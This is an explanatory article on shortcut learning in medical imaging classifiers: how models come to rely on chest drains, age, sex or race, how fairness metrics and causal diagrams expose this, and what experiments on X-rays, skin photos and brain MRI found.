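# Shortcut learning in clinical and other prediction models: how models come to rely on age, sex and other sensitive attributes, and how to test for it and reduce it

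## Shortcut learning, sensitive attributes and how a prediction model is judged

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a prediction model relies on a cue that is correlated with the right answer in its training data but may not be elsewhere. In medicine, the cue may be a sign of treatment, a quirk of one hospital's equipment, or a patient characteristic such as age, sex or race. Because records and scans reveal these characteristics and disease rates differ between groups, a model can gain accuracy by using them. That gain may disappear at another hospital, and the model tends to make errors on patients who are unusual for their group.

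Age and sex are real causes of many diseases, so doctors take them into account, and a model may reasonably do so too. It is hard to tell sound use of these attributes from harmful use, though, and the usual test scores help little.

### What a test score can detect

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "disease" and "no disease", usually by first giving each case a risk score between 0 and 1. Developers build one from labelled examples, for instance X-rays with a diagnosis attached to each. In standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average error over the n training examples as small as possible:

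(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the model's score for case x, y is the correct label, and the loss ℓ grows as the score gets further from the label. The formula does not account for how the model arrives at its score.

Developers normally set aside a random share of the data and score the finished model on it. This held-out test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same coincidental correlations in both the training and the test data.

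In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. At least three rules solve the original task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give the right answer on every image from the original source, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network learned.

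Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, define shortcut learning more precisely as a model's reliance on features that are easy to represent and that predict the label in the training data, but whose link to the label changes under relevant distribution shifts. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. This definition ties the shortcut to a particular cue, and anyone using it must specify which changes of setting matter. If Y is the label and V the cue, then P(V | Y), the frequency of the cue among patients with and without the disease, differs between the training data and other settings, while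 the disease itself looks the same on the image.

Other papers use the terms spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this scattered literature, distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model uses that correlation.

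### The chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed the errors of a network trained on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They found that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained.

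The measure they used, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one. It did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in this test set had a drain, or P(drain | pneumothorax) = 0.8 in the notation above, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Among patients not yet treated, that probability is close to 0.

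The pattern holds in other data. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and found an AUROC of 0.85 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. When they tested the same models on NIH-CXR14, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.66.

Such a gap does not quite prove that the model uses the drain, because undrained cases may be harder to recognise, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected that the labels for drained cases were more reliable. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) gives stronger evidence because its test also includes healthy lungs with drains. In three quarters of its training images, the patient had both the disease and a drain or had neither. A model with standard training reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that fit this pattern,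 but only 0.23 on those where the diseased patients had no drain and the healthy ones did. A model that only found undrained cases difficult would score near 0.5, whereas this one usually ranked the healthy patient as the sicker of the two. The test set had only 100 images, and another classifier supplied the drain labels, but mislabelled drains would have narrowed the difference between the two scores, so they cannot easily explain it.

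Newer kinds of model have the same problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six models that had learned from X-rays paired with written reports. Five were clearly better at detecting pneumothorax in images with drains, and the sixth detected it no better than chance. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a small gap when they trained a simple classifier on the features of MedCLIP, one of the six models. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, they also inspected five images and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain", so the gap is hard to interpret.

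### Sensitive attributes and errors by group

A model can use a patient's age or sex as a shortcut, just as it can use the drain. Age and sex are sensitive attributes, which are personal characteristics that raise concerns about unequal treatment. Medical studies usually consider age, sex and race. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that using such an attribute can be justified, since breast cancer, for example, is more common in women. But using it is also likely to amplify errors in atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer.

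Sex usually refers to bodily characteristics and gender to identity and social role. Most medical datasets record sex, but the meaning of the entry depends on who filled it in. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) used heart ultrasound data in which patients had reported their own sex in their health records. PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, allows "female", "male" and "other", and Pedersen and colleagues found patients in it with conflicting entries.

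Judging a model by group requires counting its errors in each group. The counts below are invented. The model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%, and doctors follow up those given 80%.

| Group | Model's risk score | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Older | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| Younger | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Younger | 20% | 120 | 480 |

The true positive rate is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags. It is 400 of 500 (80%) among the older patients and 80 of 200 (40%) among the younger. The false negative rate is the share of diseased patients whom the model misses, which is 20% among the older patients and 60% among the younger. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, which is 100 of 500 (20%) among the older patients and 20 of 500 (4%) among the younger. A difference in any of these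 rates between two groups is a fairness gap. Here the gap in the false negative rate is 40 percentage points.

All these rates depend on the cutoff. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that doctors should set the cutoff by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. For a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery, a common cutoff is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated.

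AUROC needs no cutoff. Among random pairs of one diseased and one healthy older patient, the diseased patient has the higher score in 64% and the two tie in 32%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC is 0.68 for the younger group and 0.78 for everyone together. The overall figure is respectable, but it doesn't show that the model misses most of the disease in the young. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though women at extreme risk would then be advised against surgery.

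Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the fairness criterion called equalized odds, or separation. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. With A for the group and Ŷ = 1 for a flagged patient, the condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The invented model fails this test badly but passes another common one, calibration by group, which requires the predicted risks to be accurate within each group: P(Y = 1 | A = a, R = r) = r for every group a and every score r. Among patients with a score of 80%, 400 of the 500 older patients and 80 of the 100 younger patients have the disease. The scores of 20% are just as accurate in both groups. The model can pass one test and fail the other because the two criteria generally conflict when disease rates differ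 between groups.

### Reading race from an X-ray

Hardt and colleagues explain that withholding a sensitive attribute from a model is not enough, because other inputs reveal the attribute. In medical imaging, the image itself can reveal it.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images. They used nine datasets, including three chest X-ray collections with about 209,000 patients in total. The study covered Asian, Black and White patients. On chest X-rays from the same source as the training data, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99. On the other two collections, it was between 0.96 and 0.98. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

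The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Predictions from a ninth of the image were usually almost as accurate as those from the whole image, and the models could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The AUROC was lower, at 0.75, after training on data with an equal distribution of disease, so disease may account for part of the signal. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 on a smaller set of chest X-rays.

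The paper's main text reports no test of whether radiologists can do the same. It cites a "widely held, but tacit" belief in the profession that they almost never can. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, from March 2025, directly compares a model with three radiologists with more than ten years' experience, who judged sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. It describes the model's encoding of this information as "beyond human levels".

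Duffy and colleagues trained models to predict sex and race from heart ultrasound videos from one health system and tested them on videos from another. The AUROC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They also varied the make-up of the training data, for instance so that most White patients were men and most others women. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how strongly they tied race to sex or age. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise race in these videos therefore probably came from recognising age and sex. Models predict race much more accurately from chest X-rays, and their accuracy holds up better between hospitals, but nobody has identified which features of the images make this possible.

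### Encoding and reliance

Training a network to predict race shows little about what a network learns when it is trained to find disease. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested a disease model in *Reading Race*, an early version of the same study. They trained a network only to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one that learned to predict race from the existing internal features. The new layer's AUROC was 0.86, so the disease model encoded race, meaning that its internal features contained enough information to recover it.

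Reliance is a stronger claim than encoding. A model relies on an attribute if its predictions change when its information about the attribute changes or disappears. Gichoya and colleagues move from the weaker claim to the stronger one when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability". They base this on disparities reported in other studies, and they concede that their own work established no new ones. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

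There is good evidence that how well a model's features reveal a sensitive attribute does not determine how much its performance varies with that attribute. Sourget and colleagues studied six X-ray models and found that a small network could predict sex from their features with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.97, and age with 0.77 to 0.84. Yet the models' accuracy varied more with age than with sex. Brown and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using models that detect fluid around the lungs. They trained some on data in which patients with and without the condition were of similar age, and others on data in which those with the condition were about 11 years older on average. They then compared models from both sets whose features predicted age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Per decade of patient age, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% in the models trained on balanced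 data and 47% in those trained on skewed data.

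## How a model comes to depend on age or sex

Brown and colleagues compared two sets of models whose training data differed in how strongly age was associated with disease. Such an association can be biological, or it can come from how doctors label patients and researchers select them. Causal diagrams help distinguish these origins and show why standard training produces a model that uses the association whatever its origin.

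### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each variable, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give an example with four variables:

deafness ← age → bladder cancer ← smoking

Age and smoking both raise the risk of bladder cancer, and age also causes deafness. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, two variables are statistically associated if an open path connects them, even if the path runs against some of the arrows. Deafness and bladder cancer are associated through age, their common cause (a confounder), although neither causes the other. Comparing only people of the same age, called conditioning on age, closes the path and removes the association.

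The arrows from age and smoking meet at bladder cancer, which makes it a collider. A collider keeps a path closed, so in this diagram a person's age gives no information about whether they smoke. Conditioning on the collider, for example by looking only at bladder cancer patients, opens the path. Among these patients, a young person is more likely to smoke than an old one, because a young person is less likely to get the cancer without smoking. A researcher who collected data only on a cancer ward would find this association and might mistake it for one that holds in the general population.

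### How an attribute becomes linked to the label

Jones and colleagues separate the disease, Z, from the recorded label, Y, because labels can be wrong. They also split the image into the features that the disease causes, X_Z, and the features that reveal the sensitive attribute, X_A. In the simplest case, the disease affects only X_Z and the label, and the attribute affects only X_A. Then

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

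Once the disease features are known, signs of age or sex add nothing to the prediction, unless age or sex affects the disease, the disease features or the label. Jones and colleagues call these three cases prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities, respectively.

In a prevalence disparity, the attribute affects who has the disease (age → disease → label). For example, age is a well-known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. If two brain scans show equally ambiguous signs of the disease, the older patient is more likely to have it. Chest X-ray collections also have this disparity for age. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that disease prevalence in CheXpert was significantly higher among older patients but similar in men and women.

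In a presentation disparity, the attribute affects what the disease looks like (sex → disease features ← disease). Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast density differs, so the same patch on a scan can mean different things. The disease features are a collider, and a model has to use them to make a diagnosis, which opens a path between sex and disease. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung looks different in a small chest than in a large one. Jones and colleagues add that a disease with a presentation disparity may simply be harder to detect in one group, so a fairness gap doesn't necessarily come from a flaw in the model.

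In an annotation disparity, the attribute affects the label directly (age → label). Osteoporosis and the diseases that resemble it vary in frequency with age, so doctors may give two patients with the same CT findings different diagnoses because one is older. Software can have a similar effect, because developers often label large X-ray collections by running a program over the radiologists' written reports. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) checked four such programs against three radiologists. Three of the programs erred most often in patients over 80, at an average rate of 15.8%. The fourth, GPT-4, erred most often in patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. Jia and colleagues' causal diagram has no separate node for the recorded label, so it cannot represent this kind of disparity.

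The attribute can also affect who enters the dataset. Every dataset is conditioned on selection because it contains only people who were scanned and included. If both age and disease influence selection, selection is a collider, and the two become associated in the data even if they are unrelated in the population. Brown and colleagues skewed their data this way by preferentially dropping older patients without fluid around the lungs and younger patients with it, which widened the average age difference between the two classes from about 3 years to 11.

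Researchers have also done this by accident. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020) reviewed 61 papers on models for COVID-19 that used chest X-rays or CT scans. In 16 of these papers, the comparison group came from a collection of pneumonia images in which every patient was between one and five years old. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) notes that in studies with this design, the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A model could score very well on such data by distinguishing children from adults.

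### Why standard training uses the attribute

Standard training minimises average error on the training data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the resulting scores match the frequencies in that data, P(Y | X_Z, X_A). When signs of age or sex add information, using them lowers the average error. Under a prevalence disparity, these signs indicate how likely the disease was before anyone looked at the scan. Under a presentation disparity, they help to interpret the scan, and under an annotation disparity, they help to predict what the labeller wrote. The training formula has no term that separates these cases, so if one link comes from a biological risk factor and another from a labelling mistake, the model learns from both in the same way.

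How far a model can use an attribute depends on how well the image reveals it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the risk for an image x as a weighted sum over the groups a:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The term p(y | x, a) is the risk if the patient belongs to group a, and its weight, p(a | x), is the probability that they do, given the image. If the image reveals the group almost with certainty, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the model can apply a separate rule to each group. If the image reveals little about the group, everyone gets nearly the same blend of the rules.

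Jones and Glocker tested this idea on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They first measured how accurately a network could identify the group. For sex, the AUROC was 0.98 on CheXpert X-rays but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina. For age (under 60 against 60 and over), it was 0.92 on CheXpert. They then relabelled a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained disease models on the altered labels, and tested them on correct ones. Where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9, the models lost no significant accuracy. Above 0.9, the models lost more accuracy the easier the group was to identify, mainly on patients in the mislabelled group. Because Jones and Glocker changed only the labels, this is good evidence that the models had learned a separate, faulty rule for that group.

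Detecting an attribute helps a model predict a label only if the attribute is linked to that label. Networks can detect sex from CheXpert images more accurately than age, but the diseases are about equally common in both sexes, so a model can gain little accuracy from sex through differences in prevalence. This may be why the accuracy of Sourget and colleagues' X-ray models varied more with age than with sex.

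### A worked example

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 old and 1,000 young patients. The disease affects 40% of the old and 10% of the young. In both age groups, a certain finding appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients. One model uses only the finding, and the other also uses age, which it infers from the scan. Each model gives the correct risk of disease given the information it uses.

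| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Risk from age-blind model | Risk from age-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, finding | 320 | 120 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Old, no finding | 80 | 480 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Young, finding | 80 | 180 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Young, no finding | 20 | 720 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The risks from the model that uses age can be calculated directly from the rows. Of the 440 old patients with the finding, 320 are ill, which gives a risk of 0.73. Young patients with the finding have a much lower risk because their odds of disease are lower to begin with. The finding is four times as common in the ill as in the healthy, so it multiplies the odds of disease by four in both age groups. For an old patient, the odds rise from 40:60 to 160:60. For a young patient, they rise from 10:90 to 40:90, which is a risk of only 0.31. The finding would have to be nine times as common in the ill as in the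 healthy to raise a young patient's risk to 0.5.

At a cutoff of 0.5, the age-blind model flags everyone with the finding. It classifies 1,600 of the 2,000 patients correctly (80%) and detects 80% of the ill patients in each group. The age-reading model flags only old patients who have the finding. It detects 80% of the ill old patients and none of the 100 ill young ones, yet its accuracy is higher, at 85%, because it raises 180 fewer false alarms and misses 80 more ill patients.

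Its AUROC is also higher, at 0.86 against 0.80, but within each age group both models have an AUROC of 0.80. The whole gain comes from ranking older patients above younger ones, so using age has not made the model better at telling ill people from healthy people of the same age.

The age-blind model satisfies equalized odds but is not calibrated within each age group, because it gives everyone with the finding a risk of 0.57, which is too low for older people and too high for younger people. The model that uses age is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

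Suppose both models are then used at a second hospital, where 25% of each age group is ill. Disease is as common overall and the finding is as informative as at the first hospital, but age is no longer linked to disease. The age-blind model is still 80% accurate, and its predicted risks are now correct for both groups. The age-reading model's accuracy falls to 77.5%, and it identifies 200 of the 500 ill patients, compared with 400 for the age-blind model. The age-reading model still gives young patients with the finding a risk of 31%, although 57% of them are ill.

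Both models have an AUROC of 0.80 at the second hospital, so comparing AUROCs would not reveal the problem. The harm also depends on the cutoff, because at 0.3 the two models would flag the same patients.

### Why a faint sign of disease loses to an easily read attribute

The age-reading model in the example uses age exactly as much as the data justify. Real networks can use an easy cue more than the data justify, partly because they may fail to learn the harder one. If a network in the example learned nothing about the finding and only read age, it would still have an AUROC of 0.70 at the first hospital but would do no better than chance at the second.

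Neural networks tend to rely on simple cues. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, and changing the others did not affect their predictions. This held for several kinds of network, on artificial data and on images.

In that experiment, ignoring the harder features did not reduce accuracy. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, showed that a network can favor an easy feature even when that feature is the worse predictor. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, a core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature 85% of the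 time, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so the researchers calculated that extent and counted only the network's use beyond it.

Networks trained on this data relied too much on the shortcut. This over-reliance was small in purely linear models, but it appeared with a single nonlinear layer and grew as the researchers added layers. They found the same effect with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A standard image network relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

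Age and sex have a similar advantage in a medical scan. Jia and colleagues list bone patterns and overall brightness among the group differences that affect the background of a chest X-ray regardless of disease, whereas an early sign of disease may cover only a small area. Applying Hermann and colleagues' result to scans is a plausible inference, but they didn't test age or sex.

One might hope that more data would solve the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it does so only up to a point. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message that would convey the labels of N patients to someone who already has the scans. The message consists of a prediction rule p and corrections to its predictions. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, its expected length is

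L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per patient when using the rule's predictions instead of the best possible ones. With few patients, L(p) matters most, so the model learns a crude shortcut. With more patients, it learns a more complex but more accurate rule, which may rely on real signs of disease. With very many, it learns the most accurate rule, which uses every cue that works in the training data, including cues specific to certain hospitals. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks moved between cues in the predicted order.

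In the worked example, ignoring age adds about 0.065 bits per patient to the total description length. Over 10,000 patients that comes to 650 bits, so a rule that uses age gives the shorter total description if the rule itself takes fewer than 650 extra bits to describe. Over a million patients, the limit is 65,000 bits. A model is therefore more likely to rely on age when it is trained on more patients from the same hospital.

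In models trained on real X-rays, errors begin to vary with age very early in training. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert and an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, another large collection. After one pass through the training data, they measured how far each predicted risk was from the true label. The average error at each age already fell almost linearly with age among diseased patients and rose almost linearly among healthy ones, with absolute correlations above 0.9.

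Kurian and colleagues conclude that the models rely on age too much, but the pattern alone can't establish that. The age-reading model in the worked example uses age optimally for its hospital and still produces the pattern, with an average error of 0.75 for ill young patients and 0.39 for ill old ones. To show excessive use, a researcher would need to compare the model's use of age with the ideal amount. Hermann and colleagues had that comparison, but nobody knows the ideal amount for real scans.

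### Causal shortcuts

A model has learned a causal shortcut when it uses a real cause of the disease in place of evidence of the disease, and the link between that cause and the disease changes in other settings. In the worked example, age is a causal shortcut. It can be a cause of the disease, and relying on it gave the best possible accuracy at the first hospital but did harm at the second.

Even if age is a real cause of a disease, it can be an unreliable cue, just as a chest drain can. The link between age and disease in a dataset depends on who gets scanned as well as on biology. The second hospital might scan young people only when their symptoms are severe. The young and old patients scanned there could then be equally likely to have the disease, even though age raises the risk in the population.

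Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, give a definition that covers this case. A feature is a shortcut if an open path connects it to the label in the training setting, but that path is not conserved where doctors will use the model. Their main example is a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, which predicts COVID-19 if that hospital treats many COVID-19 patients but is useless at a hospital with a different watermark. Cloudy areas in the lungs are not a shortcut, because the infection causes them everywhere. The definition also includes features that cause the disease in one setting but not in the other.

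Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not define a conserved path quantitatively. This is a gap for age, because the link between age and disease is more likely to weaken or strengthen between hospitals than to vanish as it does in the example.

Brown and colleagues define shortcut learning differently. They treat the effect of age on a model as the sum of a biological part, which may improve performance, and a shortcut part, which may do harm. They count an effect as shortcut learning only if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what is considerable. If five points of accuracy are a considerable gain, the age-reading model takes no shortcut at the first hospital by this definition. Bellamy and colleagues' definition counts its use of age as a shortcut as soon as somebody plans to use the model at the second hospital. In Brown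 and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on skewed data had a slightly higher AUROC than those trained on the original data (0.901 against 0.882), but were much less fair. Whether such a gain is worth having depends on whether it will last in the hospitals that use the model and on what use of age is acceptable there.

Jones and colleagues pair the Alzheimer's example with one in which unequal access to dermatology clinics makes a skin disease look more common in one racial group than in another. In both cases, the training data show only that disease rates differ between groups, so developers need outside knowledge about the disease and about how patients reach the clinic to tell which difference will persist elsewhere. Bellamy and colleagues recommend using such knowledge to remove shortcut features before training, for instance by cropping out the watermark. Developers cannot crop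 age out of an X-ray, and removing it would also remove useful information wherever the link between age and the disease holds.

Developers rarely use causal diagrams or other methods for building clinical prediction models that keep their performance in new populations, according to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The review found only 18 relevant papers up to August 2023, and suggests that many developers may not know about these methods.

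## Cases from clinical prediction

The disease and hospitals in the worked example were invented, but researchers have produced the same failure with data from real patients. They usually select training images so that an attribute and a diagnosis are correlated, then test the model on images without that correlation. In a few cases, they have found the failure in unaltered data.

### Heart failure on chest X-rays

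In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of shortcut learning. They used X-rays from 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The cause is often hard to identify, so at least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and images to label the cause.

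The researchers first checked which attributes a network could read from these X-rays. The AUROC was 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more. For age it was 0.72, but it reached 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 on CheXpert, which have many more patients. A network could also predict from the MIMIC-CXR images whether a patient had Medicaid insurance, with an AUROC of 0.70. Age alone predicted Medicaid insurance equally well, so the network was probably picking up signs of age.

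They then built training sets in which an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly; for example, everyone with heart failure was 63 or older and everyone else was younger. For comparison, they built training sets of similar size with no such link. They trained models on both kinds of set and tested them on the same 111 patients, among whom heart failure was unrelated to any of the attributes.

Linking sex to heart failure lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66. The public collections have no label for heart failure, so the researchers used pneumonia for those. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Linking age to the diagnosis lowered performance significantly on both public collections, but the drop among the hospital's own patients could have been due to chance. The researchers also reported a significant drop for race, but only about 1% of the 679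 patients in that training set had heart failure, so this result depends on roughly seven people.

Jabbour and colleagues also measured how well the model's heart failure score predicted patients' sex. Since sex and heart failure were unrelated in the test set, a score that reflected only heart failure should predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.5. The model with standard training reached 0.92, which is direct evidence that it relied on sex and had mostly learned to tell men from women.

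A perfect link between sex and diagnosis is an extreme case, because signs of sex then predict the diagnosis in the training data as well as signs of disease do. The researchers could not fairly compare different degrees of skew, since each required a different selection of patients. They could test whether it matters how easily a network detects a cue, using the same patients throughout. They blurred every image with one of two filters and linked the choice of filter to the diagnosis. The link did significant harm when a network could tell the filters apart with an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.98, but not when the AUROC was 0.73. Jones and Glocker later found a similar pattern for age and sex.

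The team also tried to reduce shortcut learning by pretraining the network on other tasks. They first trained it to recognise 14 findings in the two public collections, then to detect pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, where pneumonia was not linked to the attribute. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that one on the skewed heart failure data. That layer could only recombine features the network had already learned, so it had less opportunity to pick up the shortcut.

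With age as the shortcut, the remedy raised the AUROC from 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). In the experiment with sex, the heart failure score still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.84, so the remedy reduced the model's reliance on sex but did not end it. The remedy also requires a related disease without the same skew. When the researchers strongly linked the filters to pneumonia as well, most of the benefit disappeared.

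### Weaker and reversed associations

Later experiments used weaker links than the perfect one in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, studied peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. They used photoacoustic images of the calf muscles of 147 people. Photoacoustic imaging sends light into tissue and records the resulting sound, and can show how much oxygen the blood carries.

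Every training set had 48 people, half of them ill and half of them women. The researchers varied only how many of the 24 ill people were men: 12, 16, 20 or all 24. The disease was therefore equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. The overall frequency of disease was the same in every set, so it cannot explain differences in the results.

The model trained only on ill men and healthy women had an AUROC 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on one with the same skew as its training data. The model trained on balanced data did about equally well on every test set. Compared with errors in men, errors in women tended more towards missed cases and less towards false alarms as the training data linked disease more strongly to men.

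Part of this bias may arise because a model trained on no women with the disease fails to recognise how it looks in women, even if the model doesn't use sex as a cue. Knopp and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their design cannot distinguish it from a shortcut. Their samples were also small, with only 40 people available for testing, and they did not control for age.

As further evidence of shortcut learning, the researchers showed that features learned for predicting disease could also be used to predict sex, and vice versa. They froze the disease model trained on balanced data and retrained its last layer to predict sex. Its AUROC was 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 of a network trained to predict sex. But this model's performance hardly changed with the link between sex and disease, so although it encoded sex, there is little sign that it used sex to predict disease.

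Researchers tested more moderate associations using skin lesion images from the ISIC archive, a public collection of mostly magnified skin photographs. These photographs usually show no body part that would reveal a patient's sex, but a network trained on 45,924 of them predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.78 on images from other hospitals.

The researchers then trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. They selected images to set the odds ratio, the odds of melanoma among images of women divided by the odds among images of men. A ratio of 1 means no association. In each experiment, they reversed the association in the test images, so a ratio of 0.5 in training, for example, became 2 in testing.

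Performance stayed high on new images with the same association as the training data, and improved as the association grew stronger. It fell on the images from other hospitals, where the association was reversed. With ratios of 0.5 in training and 2 in testing, the AUROC was 6% lower than with no association. When sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, the networks did worse than chance, as Kina and Petersen's chest drain model did.

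The same researchers investigated how the first network recognised sex. They reweighted the test images so that visible hair was equally common in men and women, and measured how much the AUROC fell. Hair accounted for about 37% of the network's performance above chance. Hair and six other cues, including age, redness and rulers in the photograph, together accounted for about 44%, leaving more than half unexplained. Body hair is a physical difference between the sexes, but a ruler reflects how someone took the picture, so the network may be relying partly on a clinic's habits.

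Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, also tested models on data where an association from training was reversed, this time using brain MRI scans. They first showed that networks could identify sex and race from scans in three datasets. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect model. The scores for sex were 0.87 to 0.94. The scores for race were 0.97 to 0.99 for White people but 0.77 to 0.93 for Black people, of whom there were far fewer.

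The researchers then trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. In the skewed training sets, most people with the disease came from one group and most of those without it came from the other. The test sets had the opposite pattern. Networks trained on sex-skewed data did clearly worse than networks trained and tested on similar mixes of people, especially at recognising Alzheimer's disease. Their accuracy generally fell for combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training and rose for common ones, as it would if the networks relied on sex.

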